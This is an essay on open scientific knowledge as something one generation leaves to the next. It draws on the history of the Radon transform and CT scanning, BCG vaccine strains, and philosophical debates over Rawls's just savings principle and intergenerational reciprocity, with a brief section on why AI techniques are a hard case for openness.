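# Open scientific knowledge as something one generation leaves to the next

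## What it means to leave knowledge to later generations

Every generation inherits knowledge, adds to it and hands it on. Philosophers and economists who ask what the living owe to later generations usually count knowledge among the things one generation can leave the next, alongside buildings, institutions, natural resources and debts. Many scientists also believe in open science, the practice of making publications, data, methods and software available for anyone to read, check and reuse. Together, these ideas suggest that sharing knowledge openly is one of the main ways a generation provides for its successors. This claim is easier to defend for some kinds of knowledge than for others, and techniques for building artificial intelligence (AI) are a hard case.

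### A theorem of 1917

In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon published a paper in the proceedings of the Saxon society of sciences in Leipzig. He considered a quantity that varies from point to point across a flat surface. He proved that the totals of this quantity along every straight line across the surface determine its value at every point, and he gave a formula for calculating it. He had no practical application in mind. The journal *Inverse Problems* marked the paper's centenary with a special issue, *The first 100 years of the Radon transform* (2018).

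The application that made it famous is medical. When an X-ray beam of intensity $I_0$ enters the body along a line $L$ and comes out with intensity $I$, the tissue along the way has absorbed the difference, and

$$\ln\left(\frac{I_0}{I}\right) = \int_L f \, ds$$

where $f$ is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which the tissue at each point weakens the beam. A detector can measure the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the total of $f$ along one line, which is what Radon's theorem needs. Beams sent through a slice of the body from every direction therefore determine a picture of the slice.

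For about forty years nobody seems to have made that connection. In 1956 the physicist Allan Cormack was supervising the use of radioactive isotopes at a Cape Town hospital when he noticed that doctors planned radiotherapy from charts that treated the body as one uniform material. To do better they would need a map of $f$. Cormack recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It* (1979), that he searched the literature for a method and found none. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) reports that he also asked mathematicians in Cape Town, who knew of none either. So he solved the problem himself, on and off over several years, tested the solution on a disc of aluminium and plastic, and published in 1963 and 1964. The papers received "virtually no response", although a Swiss avalanche research centre asked for a reprint. He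 learned of Radon's work only in the early 1970s, along with solutions that others had reached in statistics in 1936 and in radio astronomy in 1956.

A group in Kyiv had also solved the problem before him. In *About one scheme of tomography*, Korenblum, Tetelbaum and Tyutin (1958) took the Fourier transform of the unknown slice, which describes the slice as a sum of waves. They showed that the line totals at one angle give this transform along one direction, so the totals at all angles give the whole transform, which can be inverted to recover the slice. They also designed a machine with a television tube to read the X-ray film and an analogue circuit to compute the integral, and they expected it to produce a picture of 10,000 elements in about five minutes. A first version was under construction at the Kiev Polytechnic Institute when Tetelbaum died in November 1958. Alex Gustschin, who translated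 the 1958 paper into English, thinks the project probably ended with him. Gustschin adds that the Kyiv papers were not mentioned in Western literature until 1983.

Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built the first clinical computed tomography (CT) scanner without any of this mathematics. In late 1967 he worked out by hand the nine numbers in a three-by-three grid from their sums along rows, columns and diagonals. He and a colleague then wrote a program to do the same for larger grids. On 1 October 1971 his machine scanned its first living patient, a woman with a suspected brain tumour, which surgeons then removed. CT is now routine. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* estimates that American patients had 93 million CT examinations in 2023.

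Each of those examinations involves solving a version of the problem Radon posed. But the inventors of CT hardly inherited his solution. Although his paper was in print the whole time, Cormack and the Kyiv group had to work out the same result again, apparently without knowing the paper existed.

### Six steps from finder to user

Leaving knowledge to later generations takes six steps: discovery, recording, release, preservation, understanding and use. The first four went smoothly for Radon's theorem. Radon found the result and wrote out the proof, a learned society printed it, and libraries kept the volumes.

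It failed at the stage of understanding, which takes more than being able to read. A later person has to find the record, follow it, and recognise that it answers their question. A hospital physicist who wants to know how tissue absorbs gamma rays has no obvious reason to look in a forty-year-old volume of German mathematics. Cormack says the few mathematicians who knew the paper before the 1960s were applying it to partial differential equations. The Kyiv paper faced more ordinary obstacles, since few Western readers could get hold of it and fewer could read Russian.

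Use is a separate step because someone can understand a method and lack the means to carry it out. From 1967, a group at Siemens under Friedrich Gudden also saw that X-ray measurements could yield cross-sections. They worked out that matching the sharpness of ordinary X-ray pictures would take more calculation than any computer of the day could do, and dropped the project. Hounsfield accepted coarser pictures, but even his prototype depended on a mainframe at another site and scanned only about 70 patients in its first six months. Schulz and colleagues think CT could not have spread widely without the minicomputer, which happened to arrive at about the same time.

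Preservation is easy to overlook with a theorem, since a reprinted formula is as good as the original. It is much harder with the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, which is a living bacterium. Albert Calmette and Camille Guérin weakened a cattle strain by transferring it to a fresh culture about 231 times between 1908 and 1921. Laboratories around the world then received the strain, and each kept its own line alive by further transfers. *Reference genome and comparative genome analysis for the WHO reference strain* recounts how the lines drifted apart and came to differ in how well they protected people. A frozen seed lot in 1956 halted the drift, together with a 1966 World Health Organization recommendation that manufacturers stay within twelve transfers of a freeze-dried stock. According to *COVID-19 and Beyond*, the strain had been transferred about 1,173 times by 1961, when freeze-drying had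 made constant transfers unnecessary. For decades, then, nobody could keep the vaccine the same, although its release went well and its use never stopped. Over 100 million newborns a year now receive it.

BCG also shows that reaching the last step does not guarantee a good result. In 1930, 72 infants in Germany died after receiving a contaminated batch, and the country stopped BCG vaccination the following year.

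### Sharing, copying and keeping out

Economists sort goods by rivalry and excludability, and *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the standard account of how these properties apply to knowledge. A good is nonrival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A design for a new disk drive is nonrival because any number of factories can build from it at once. An engineer's ability to add is rival because she cannot be in two places or work on many problems at the same time. A good is excludable if someone can keep people from using it by law, secrecy or technical means. Computer code is nonrival but excludable, since its owner can restrict its use through copyright or encryption. Radon's theorem, once printed, was nonrival and almost entirely nonexcludable.

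Thomas Jefferson described both properties in an 1813 letter (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*). He compares a person who receives an idea to one who lights a taper from another's flame without taking any light from it. In a passage quoted less often, he adds that the owner of an idea can keep it exclusive only by keeping it to himself, and that once he divulges it, the person who receives it cannot get rid of it. Release is the hardest of the six steps to reverse, because nobody can make readers forget a published method. A library, by contrast, can recover from years of neglect if one copy survives somewhere.

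Not everything that people know can be written down. Codified knowledge has been written down or stored, as Radon's formula has. Tacit knowledge exists only in people's skills and practice. Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces the line to his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

Harry Collins, who studies how scientists pass on skills, says in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, that in the early days of one type of gas laser, everyone who tried to build it from written articles alone failed. The circuit diagram was correct, but a builder working from it would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory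 had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and they copied it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) reports that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire crystals hold a vibration, partly because they lacked such tacit knowledge.

The difference matters more across generations than between colleagues, because colleagues can visit each other. Romer points out that a person's skills are lost at death, while a mathematical result or a blueprint remains. If Gustschin is right, this is roughly what happened in Kyiv, where the article remained after Tetelbaum died but the ability to finish the machine was lost.

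### Options, and how they disappear

The option set of a person or a generation is the set of actions they can actually take. Radon's theorem had already been proved by 1920, but a doctor that year who suspected a brain tumour did not have a CT scan in her option set, because nobody had built a machine that used the theorem. Her successor in 1975 could order the scan if the hospital owned a scanner.

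Foreclosure occurs when something people do, or fail to do, takes an option away from their successors. If a laboratory lets the only culture of a strain die, no later researcher can work with that strain. Even an act that looks purely generous can foreclose an option. By Jefferson's reasoning, whoever publishes a secret takes away everyone's later option of keeping it secret. Usually nobody misses that option, but they might if the secret is a weapon design.

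### Three claims that people run together

Someone might support the claim that we should publish everything we find out with two others: that we owe it to the future, and that nobody is ever worse off for knowing more. Any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false.

The debt claim is that knowledge is part of what we owe to successors. It appears in philosophy, for instance in John Rawls's account of just savings, and in law and economics. The Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights' *Our Posterity* (2026) argues that we owe later people the means to build a world of their own choosing, rather than a particular world that we choose. The essay takes this idea from the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, who called it the conservation of options. In practice, it means handing down a stock of natural, human, manufactured, social and knowledge capital no smaller than the one we inherited.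 None of this implies openness, since a guild that trained each new generation of members in its secrets would also be passing on knowledge, though only to a few.

The openness claim is that letting anyone read, check and reuse knowledge is the best way to get it to later generations. Someone can fully accept the debt claim and still doubt this one. They may think that inventors need a period of exclusive use as an incentive to invent, or they may have seen how little printing alone did for Radon's theorem. But openness has to be compared with real alternatives. Cormack failed to find Radon's paper even though it was published, and he would hardly have been more likely to find it if it had not been.

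The more-choices claim is that additional knowledge always leaves successors with more choices. This holds for one person by herself, who can ignore a theorem she has no use for, but it need not hold for a whole generation. Although knowledge is nonrival, what some people do with it can change what others can do. If someone publishes an easy way to open a common lock, burglars gain a course of action, and householders lose the option of relying on that lock. A single clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that more knowledge always means more choices, but not the weaker claim that it usually does.

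The debt claim does not depend on the more-choices claim either. *Our Posterity* values each part of the inheritance by what it can contribute to wellbeing, and it allows one asset to shrink while another grows. On that view, a longer list of findings is not necessarily a larger inheritance.

### Passing on and publishing

Passing knowledge on to people who live later is different from publishing it for anyone alive now who wants to read it. In ordinary science, printing an article does both, because it reaches current readers and leaves hundreds of copies on shelves for future ones. This is probably why few people distinguish the two.

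But either can happen without the other. When an archive's keepers seal it for fifty years, they leave knowledge to successors but withhold it from contemporaries. A programmer who puts code on a website that goes offline a few years later shares it with contemporaries but doesn't leave it to successors. Of the six steps, the keepers put preservation before release, and the programmer leaves preservation out.

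A sealed archive gives later generations only the knowledge, while a publication also gives them the results of what earlier readers did with it, good and bad. For CT, those results were fifty years of better machines and trained radiologists, which no archive could have supplied. For the lock, they would be fifty years of burglaries and, hopefully, better locks.

### Why AI techniques are a hard case

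An AI technique is a method for building or running AI systems, such as an algorithm, a training recipe or an architecture (the plan by which a system's parts connect). It is distinct from a trained model, which is the system produced by applying the technique to data. AI techniques are nonrival (one person's use leaves no less for others), and much of what matters in them is written down, often as working code. A competent reader with enough computing power may therefore be able to use a technique within weeks of its release, whereas Radon's 1917 theorem took decades to be put to use. That delay was a waste, but a similar delay for a dangerous technique would also give people time to prepare for it.

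The claim that open knowledge gives later generations more choices is harder to defend for such techniques because they are general. The same training method can serve a hospital, a laboratory studying how to keep AI systems under control, and someone planning a cyberattack. If the method is passed on openly, later generations will have more choices because they can study it, correct it and build on it without anyone's permission. They will also inherit whatever its first users built. If those users have by then created systems that nobody can withdraw, or handed over decisions that nobody can take back, later generations will be unable to decide for themselves whether and how to take those steps.

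## Knowledge as saving in Rawls's theory of justice

The best-known philosophical version of the debt claim comes from John Rawls, in section 44 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Rawls asked how much each generation must save for later ones, and he counted knowledge as part of those savings. He did not discuss whether a generation should also publish that knowledge.

Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it, so that none of them can favour the rich or the talented. He calls this imagined situation the original position and the people in it the parties. He thinks they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last condition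 is called the difference principle.

### The argument of section 44

Rawls begins by asking how large an income the state should guarantee the poorest, given that inequalities must benefit them. He thinks the state should stop raising taxes on the better off before nearly everyone has the same, because the least advantaged include the poorest members of later generations. Each generation has to preserve the gains of culture and civilisation, keep its just institutions intact, and put aside capital, which can mean investing in machines or in education. So the state can raise the guaranteed income only until further taxes would reduce the necessary savings, or would harm the economy so much that today's poorest become worse off.

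Rawls doubts that anyone can say exactly how much saving is necessary, but he thinks some answers are clearly wrong. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, might ask a poor generation for enormous sacrifices, because capital is productive and a great many people may live later. Applying the difference principle between generations would lead to too little saving. The earliest generation is usually the poorest, and later people cannot send anything back to it, so the best way to help it is to let it save nothing. Rawls concludes that saving needs a rule of its own, the just savings principle.

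Rawls returns to the original position to find the rule for saving. The parties all live at the same time, but they do not know which generation they belong to, or whether their society is agricultural or industrial. They must agree on a schedule that sets a rate of saving for each level of wealth, and be willing to follow it whichever generation they turn out to belong to. Rawls suggests that they imagine themselves as parents and balance what they would put aside for their children against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents. He expects them to choose low rates for poor societies and higher rates for richer ones, where saving is less of a burden.

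During Rawls's accumulation stage, a society must add to its capital until it can support just institutions under which everyone can exercise the basic liberties. In the steady state that follows, justice requires no further net saving, though people may save more if they like. The society only has to maintain those institutions and their material base. Rawls stresses that this final stage need not be very rich, and he even suspects that great wealth would get in the way of a good society.

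Rawls notes in a parenthesis that capital includes not only factories and machines but also "the knowledge and culture, as well as the techniques and skills" on which just institutions and "the fair value of liberty" depend. Liberty has its fair value, roughly, when poorer citizens can make real use of their political rights.

Rawls's definition of capital covers a good deal of knowledge, since a society without trained judges or a working knowledge of public health would struggle to be just. But it doesn't cover everything people know. In 1917 nobody could have said how Radon's theorem would help hospitals, let alone how it would support liberty. A technique for tracking dissidents may be as hard to develop as any other knowledge, but it would not count as capital under this definition, because it makes just institutions harder to maintain.

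### Three generations in numbers

As an invented example of the schedule, suppose that each generation produces one unit of goods for each unit of capital it inherits, counting buildings, machines and knowledge together as capital. A tenth of the capital disappears in each generation unless people repair the machines and teach the young what the old know. Just institutions need 150 units of capital, and the society starts with 100. The parties have agreed on a net saving rate of 20% of output at 100 units of capital, 25% at 120, and zero at 150 or more.

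| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital inherited (and output) | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Repairs | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Teaching existing knowledge | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| New buildings and machines | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Research | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Left to live on | 70 | 78 | 135 |
| Capital passed on | 120 | 150 | 150 |

The third generation has no duty to do research, but it spends more on teaching than any generation before it because it has more knowledge that could be lost. If the second generation had put up every planned building but neglected to teach, it would have passed on 143 units instead of 150. Its successors would then have had less than just institutions need, even with all the buildings intact. So in Rawls's theory the duty to preserve knowledge lasts longer than the duty to discover it. The two duties are not entirely separate, though. When bacteria become resistant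 to an antibiotic, a society has to find a new one just to stay as healthy as it was.

The example also shows why the difference principle cannot set the savings rate. If no generation made net savings, each would have 90 units to live on, so the worst-off generation would get 90 instead of 70. Maximizing what the worst-off generation gets would therefore mean no net saving, and the society would never reach 150.

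It is less clear how much a society must preserve once it has more than it needs. Suppose a fourth generation inherits 180 units because its parents saved more than they had to. If it only has to maintain just institutions, it may let its capital fall to 150 and close some archives and language departments. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, Rawls also holds that people in the steady state ought to leave at least the equivalent of what they received. In that case the fourth generation must pass on 180. It could still close the archives if it left something of equal value in their place.

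### Why the parties would save at all

Rawls had trouble explaining why the parties would agree to save anything. They all belong to the same generation, though they do not know which one. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. They would give something up by saving and get nothing in return.

To explain why the parties would save for later generations, Rawls assumed in 1971 that they represent family lines and care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected in 1977 that he was building the answer into the premises. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt, 2016) instead points out that most people already care a great deal about their children, and climate change is happening anyway. If a society leaves too little to its successors, a lack of affection is probably not the reason.

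Rawls eventually dropped the assumption. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* keeps the family lines but adds that the parties must wish all earlier generations to have followed the same principle. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he relies on this test alone. According to *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle* (Pontin, 2019), Rawls credited the idea to conversations with Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and to English, who had published it independently. Under the test, a party who wants to save nothing must also be content for her predecessors to have saved nothing. If she turns out to be in the third generation in the example, she would have 90 units to live on instead of 135.

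The test fits knowledge well, because people can often say what they wish their predecessors had done with it. Cormack, for example, might have wished that somebody had made Radon's paper easier to find. Pontin sees a general advantage in looking to the past, because past generations existed and we can look up what they left us, whereas we can only guess what future people will need. Brian Barry, an early critic of Rawls, rejected this approach. He argued that we cannot do anything for the dead, so our relations with them can be neither just nor unjust. That seems right about the dead, but Rawls only uses them to work out what the living owe to people who come later.

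Brandstedt also doubts the test because it requires the parties to have one particular desire, although the original position otherwise leaves their desires open, and because it seems to have no purpose except to produce the result Rawls wanted. He would rather add the "sustainability of values" to Rawls's list of primary goods, which are things people need whatever their plans, such as rights, income and self-respect. The term means some assurance that the things people value will continue after them. He draws here on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who conjectured that many activities would lose their point for us if we knew that nobody would come after us.

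Cancer research is one of Brandstedt's examples, and his proposal may work better for science than for almost anything else, since researchers often start work they do not expect to finish. He argues that even someone who cares only about present pleasure has the same reason to save as everyone else, because in the original position they do not know that this is what they care about. The proposal's weakness is that wanting a practice to continue does not settle how much to spend on it, since a society could keep cancer research going with one small laboratory.

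### Whether the duty to add knowledge ever ends

In the steady state, Rawls requires no further growth in capital, and therefore no research beyond what is needed to maintain existing capital. Several philosophers think he ends the duty to save at the wrong point, but they disagree about whether it should end earlier or later.

In *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, Marcos Picchio (2024) thinks that saving should never stop. He points out that the later test doesn't explain why the parties would risk belonging to the first generation that saves, which has no savers before it and gains nothing from the arrangement. They cannot calculate their chances, because they do not know how many generations there will be. If they followed the cautious rule called maximin, they would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is to save nothing. But Picchio argues that maximin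 makes sense only when the worst outcome is hard to accept and there is little to gain by taking a chance. Because the early saving rates are low and the possible gains are large, he recommends maximax, the rule of choosing the option whose best outcome is best.

He then gives the parties an option that Rawls never offered them, a "positive savings principle" under which every generation leaves its successors somewhat richer. His illustrative numbers for living standards are these:

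| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive savings | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

The best outcome is to live late under positive savings, so maximax selects it.

Maximax might also select a monstrous schedule. Picchio considers an "aggressive" one, on which every generation lives at level 1 until a final one enjoys fabulous wealth. He replies that the parties can imagine being the first generation but not the last, because Rawls treats society as a system of cooperation with no foreseeable end. This reply rules out the aggressive schedule but leaves a milder version of the problem. Among the schedules that raise living standards for ever, the steepest one that early generations could tolerate makes people at any late date the richest. Maximax would seem to favour that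 schedule, although Picchio wants gentle growth.

Picchio also thinks that Rawls's steady state lets later generations free-ride. In the three-generation example, the second generation saves 42 units and the third only 15, although the third is much richer. A defender of Rawls can answer that the third generation hands on everything it received. Picchio adds a historical argument from the economist Benjamin Friedman, who links growth to open and democratic societies and stagnation to their decline, but Picchio concedes that the link is controversial.

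Picchio concedes that each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, so a very rich society might have to save a great deal to grow only slightly. He also notes that technological change is arguably the main source of growth. If so, a rich society that followed his principle would probably do so more by making discoveries than by building factories, and research would become a permanent duty.

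Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries come close to the opposite view. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, defines saving as passing on more capital than a generation inherited, and counts technology and culture as capital. Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, argue that followers of Rawls should in principle consider such saving in the steady state unfair, just as they would consider it unfair to pass on less. Applying maximin shows why. If the third generation puts aside ten extra units, it withholds them from its own poorest members and gives them to people who, without them, would have been no worse off than the third generation.

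A steady-state society that funds a research council might therefore be wronging its poor, unless the research falls under one of the exceptions that Gaspart and Gosseries allow. One exception is growth that is compatible with maximin, and much research seems to qualify. A new vaccine helps the poorest people alive now as well as their successors, and because knowledge is nonrival, passing on the recipe takes nothing from today's poor. A generation that leaves a factory behind could have spent the money on itself, but withholding a vaccine recipe would not have freed any resources for its poor. So the objection applies mainly to expensive research that will bring benefits only after everyone now alive is dead. Radon's theorem took almost that long to become useful, but proving it presumably required little besides his own time.

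In *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, Daniel Attas (2009) takes a more permissive view and treats just savings as a clause within the difference principle. Picchio reads him as allowing saving beyond the steady state as long as it benefits the least advantaged, which the vaccine would do. Gosseries (2019), in *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?*, argues that it can be unjust in one respect for us to be better off than dead people who saved for us, even if neither side wronged the other.

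Steven Wall's objection applies beyond the steady state. Rawls thinks it fair for the first generation to live on 70 units instead of 90 so that the third can have 135. He therefore seems to accept that a large gain for better-off people can justify a loss for worse-off people, and it is unclear why he should reject the same trade among people who live at the same time. Wall (2003), in *Just savings and the difference principle*, concludes that the reasoning behind just savings gives us reason to abandon the difference principle for something less egalitarian. As Picchio explains, Wall means prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. A prioritarian could support research indefinitely, provided the expected gains were large compared with what the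 poor gave up to pay for it.

Picchio replies that the difference principle rests on reciprocity, which lets the better off gain only if others gain too, and not on priority for the worse off. That explains why Rawls applies the principle among contemporaries, but not why the poorest generation should accept a loss. Gaspart and Gosseries suggest a better answer when they base the accumulation stage on the priority of equal liberty. The first generation gives up income so that its successors can have equal liberties, which Rawls always ranked above income. He can therefore defend the sacrifice without agreeing that more money for the rich can make up for less money for the poor. This defence no longer applies once a society reaches 150 units, because further saving raises income but adds no liberty, but Rawls stops requiring saving at that point too.

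### From saving knowledge to sharing it

None of these principles requires a society to publish what it knows. A society could keep its research secret inside a state academy and still do what Rawls asks, as long as it brought its capital to 150 and established just institutions.

Still, openness is a cheap way to save. Rawls lets poor generations save less because saving is painful for them, and because the parties must be able to accept the schedule in good faith even if their society turns out to be poor. The first generation in the example spends 5 units on its research. It can then let everyone read the results for very little more, so its poverty hardly excuses keeping them secret. Openness can cost more if inventors fund their research by selling exclusive use of the results, because giving the results away may leave less money for the next project.

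The later test also gives openness some support. A party who did not know her generation would presumably want her predecessors to have published whatever might help her, since a secret academy can die out or lose its knowledge. But if some readers could have used a finding to wreck the courts or elections she relies on, she would prefer that her predecessors had withheld it, or at least waited to publish it until someone had a defence. How far the test supports openness therefore depends on the kind of knowledge and on what people would do with it before a defence existed.

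The steady state weakens the case for a duty to publish. Once a society has reached it, people do most new research because they want to. Rawls's savings principle gives no reason why a scientist who discovers something in her spare time should have to release it. Freedom of speech, one of Rawls's basic liberties, protects her if she publishes but does not oblige her to. It is hard to say how far this applies to rich countries today. They may well have passed the modest level of wealth Rawls had in mind, but few people would call their institutions fully just. On his view, they still have to save, but only to make those institutions just, and a study of how to run fair elections would count towards that more clearly than a faster way to make phones.

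Picchio notes that Rawls treats just savings as part of domestic justice, the principles that hold within a single society. Its members save for those who will later live under the same institutions, but a published paper is available to people in every country. The just savings principle gives no direct weight to what foreign readers gain from the paper, or to the harm they might do to one another with it. A Rawlsian argument for publishing to the whole world therefore needs a view about what societies owe each other, which Rawls treats as a separate subject.

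A society does, however, have a purely domestic reason to let foreigners read its research. They may find mistakes or make improvements that the society's own descendants can use. They also keep copies, so if a war destroys the national library, those descendants may be able to recover its contents from abroad.

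## Duties that come from having inherited knowledge

Rawls works out what people would agree to if they did not know when they would live. A more everyday argument for the debt claim starts with what people know they have received from earlier generations. A doctor who orders a CT scan relies on the work of Radon, Hounsfield and many others she will never meet, and she has paid them nothing. Several writers think that such benefits create duties, but they disagree about what the duties are and who could complain if she ignored them.

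Gosseries introduces the subject with the notices that hikers find in unstaffed mountain huts. Under one notice, hikers should leave the hut as clean as they would have liked to find it, which is close to Rawls's later test. Under another, they should leave it as clean as they found it, so what they received determines what they owe.

### Indirect reciprocity

Reciprocity usually means giving something back to the person who gave it. Nobody can repay the dead, so in indirect reciprocity the recipient gives to a third party. Gosseries divides the version that runs from older to younger generations into two maxims. The justificatory maxim is that the current generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one. The substantive maxim is that the current generation must pass on capital at least equivalent to what it inherited.

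The duty that comes from inheriting knowledge is mainly a duty to preserve what was inherited. Suppose a generation inherits the medicine of its day, discovers a cure for malaria and then burns its notes on the cure. It has still done its duty, because its successors get as much as it got. Gosseries notes that we could regard every generation as a first generation with respect to whatever it discovers, and a first generation has no predecessor whose gift could create such a duty.

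Still, keeping the total constant can require new knowledge, as it does when antibiotics stop working. In *Teorías de la justicia intergeneracional* (2015), Gosseries points out that a generation that burns oil has to replace it, and that the only available replacement is technology, such as better solar power. Technology lasts only if people know how to use it, so leaving computers to successors who can't operate them is pointless. As the oil runs down, technology makes up more of the inheritance, so he concludes that each generation must spend more on educating its children than its parents spent on educating it. He accepts that this has limits, because education takes time and most technology needs some materials that will also run out.

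Neither maxim requires openness, since a secretive guild could satisfy both. Harmful knowledge is harder to fit into this framework, because Gosseries compares theories by the size of the "basket" that each generation hands on and deliberately sets aside its contents. A generation could presumably replace a recipe for poison gas with something else of equal value. But if the recipe makes successors worse off, it never belonged in the basket, and the generation need not replace it.

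The best-known objection is that people owe nothing for a gift they didn't ask for. Gosseries replies that someone who takes the inheritance and passes nothing on is like a passenger who rides the train without a ticket, at the expense of all the generations that made sacrifices to keep it running. The comparison fits archives and schools better than it fits ideas. Archives and schools cost money every year, so a generation that used the knowledge and let them decay would be living off upkeep that others had paid for. Reading Radon's proof costs nobody else anything, because the proof is nonrival. The reply therefore supports a duty to pay for preservation and teaching more than a duty to pay for the ideas themselves.

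Fausto Corvino doubts that inheriting something from earlier generations creates a duty to later ones. In *Why we need future generations* (2022), he imagines inviting someone to lunch, expecting to be invited back, and then having to leave the city for good. He argues that his guest does not owe lunch to a stranger instead. He adds that people mostly build things like railways for their own use, and that these "arrive" in later generations because they outlast their builders. CT scanners fit this description, since EMI presumably built them to sell to the hospitals of the 1970s. Published science fits only partly, because many scientists hope that later people will use their results.

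Corvino also warns of a domino effect. If what a generation owes depends on what it received, one bad generation lowers the standard for everyone after it. People whose parents let the libraries burn would owe their own children only the books that survived.

Gosseries has a more general doubt about reciprocity. Most people think society owes care to someone born with severe disabilities, and they don't base the amount on what she will give in return. If we owe her care for some other reason, we may owe things to our successors for the same reason.

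One defence of a duty to share inherited knowledge is that the inheritance is too large and too intimate to treat like an ordinary gift. Corvino cites Matthias Fritsch for the idea that what we inherit becomes part of who we are, which makes it too big not to share. Unlike a gift such as lunch, some of what we inherit cannot be refused, including the language we learned to think in.

### Born in debt

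The French politician Léon Bourgeois, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1920, built a political programme on this idea. In *Solidarité* (1896, third edition 1902), he argued that everyone is born a debtor. A child's food comes from plants and animals that people spent centuries improving, and each word she learns contains ideas from her ancestors. She will never know how many people laboured and failed before her schoolbook and the tool she is handed in the workshop became so easy to use. Her debt grows as she gets older because she uses more of what others made.

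Bourgeois then argues that she should repay her debt to those who come after her, because the dead built up this capital for everyone who would ever be born, not for one generation or group. He calls the inheritance "a legacy from all the past to all the future". Each generation is only its usufructuary, the legal term for someone who may use a property and enjoy its fruits but must hand it on intact.

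He goes further than Gosseries's maxims by also requiring each generation to increase the inheritance. He argues that every age has added to what it received, and that a living thing that stops developing begins to die. This argument is weak, because the fact that people have always added to knowledge doesn't show that they must. *Social debt and the quasi-contract*, by Chassagnon, Chapas and Haned (2026), criticises him for the same kind of step, inferring that people have duties to one another from the fact that they depend on one another.

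Bourgeois has a more careful answer to the objection about unrequested gifts. French civil law recognised quasi-contracts, which create obligations without any agreement. For example, someone who receives a payment they were not owed must return it. Bourgeois thought society rested on a quasi-contract. In his view, when circumstances bring people together before they can negotiate, the law should enforce the terms they would have accepted if they had all been consulted as free equals. He called this a contract "retroactively consented" and thought the state could enforce it, for instance through taxes.

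The quasi-contract shows how a debt could exist without consent, but it doesn't set its size. As Chassagnon and colleagues explain, Bourgeois conceded that nobody could calculate the debt and proposed that people pool their risks and advantages instead, as in insurance. Liberals feared that a debt without a limit would justify almost any demand by the state, while the socialist Jean Jaurès found the programme too timid.

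The same article compares him with the philosopher George Klosko, who argues that people who benefit from essential public services owe a contribution even if they never asked for the services. Klosko's version is easier to accept because it is narrower. Everyone would plausibly have agreed to help maintain knowledge of clean water and vaccination, but it is less plausible that they would have agreed to pay for all of pure mathematics.

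Bourgeois comes closer to requiring openness than the other writers on inheritance discussed so far. If the dead left their knowledge to everyone born after them, a small group that keeps it secret is taking something meant for others. In a later lecture quoted by Chassagnon and colleagues, Bourgeois also wanted access to social benefits to be "open to all". But he was thinking of education and social insurance, and a country can give every child a good education without publishing every discovery.

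He seems to have assumed that knowledge of nature will usually serve civilisation, so he has no separate rule for harmful knowledge. The quasi-contract could supply one. People consulted as free equals would hardly agree to pass on instructions for starting an epidemic to anyone who wanted them, but they might let a few laboratories keep the knowledge needed to stop one.

### A duty not to destroy

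Annette Baier, Lukas Meyer and Janna Thompson defend a more modest duty that does not treat the inheritance as a loan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, living people owe respect to the highly valuable goods that their predecessors left to them and to later people, and to their contemporaries' valuable future-oriented projects. They must therefore not wilfully destroy those goods or the social practices that make such projects possible.

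The view of Baier, Meyer and Thompson fills a gap in accounts based on future people's rights. On one such account, future people have a right not to fall below some threshold of wellbeing, such as having their basic needs met. Burning the only records of an extinct language would not leave anyone's basic needs unmet, so on this account it probably would not violate any future person's rights. Many people would still think it was wrong. On Baier, Meyer and Thompson's view, the arsonist wrongs the people who made and preserved the records, and the scholars now working on them. Future people benefit from the duty not to destroy the records, but the duty does not depend on their having a right to them.

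The view also avoids Corvino's lunch objection. Someone who inherits a great painting she never wanted may not owe anyone a painting in return, but it would still be wrong for her to burn it.

It is harder to say whether anyone can wrong the dead. Gosseries argues that we can have duties to the dead only if they exist in some morally relevant way, which many people deny, and he thinks a liberal state should not base its policies on such a disputed belief. If he is right, the living scholars still have a complaint about the fire. But if nobody alive cares about the records, the only people who could have been wronged are dead. This is often true of obscure knowledge, and it was nearly true of Radon's paper for decades.

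The word "wilfully" also limits how far the duty applies to knowledge. Nobody set out to destroy the Kyiv tomography project or to let the BCG strains drift apart, so a duty that forbids only deliberate destruction would not have required anyone to prevent either loss. It also does not require new discoveries or directly require openness, although closing science down altogether might destroy a practice that many long-term projects depend on.

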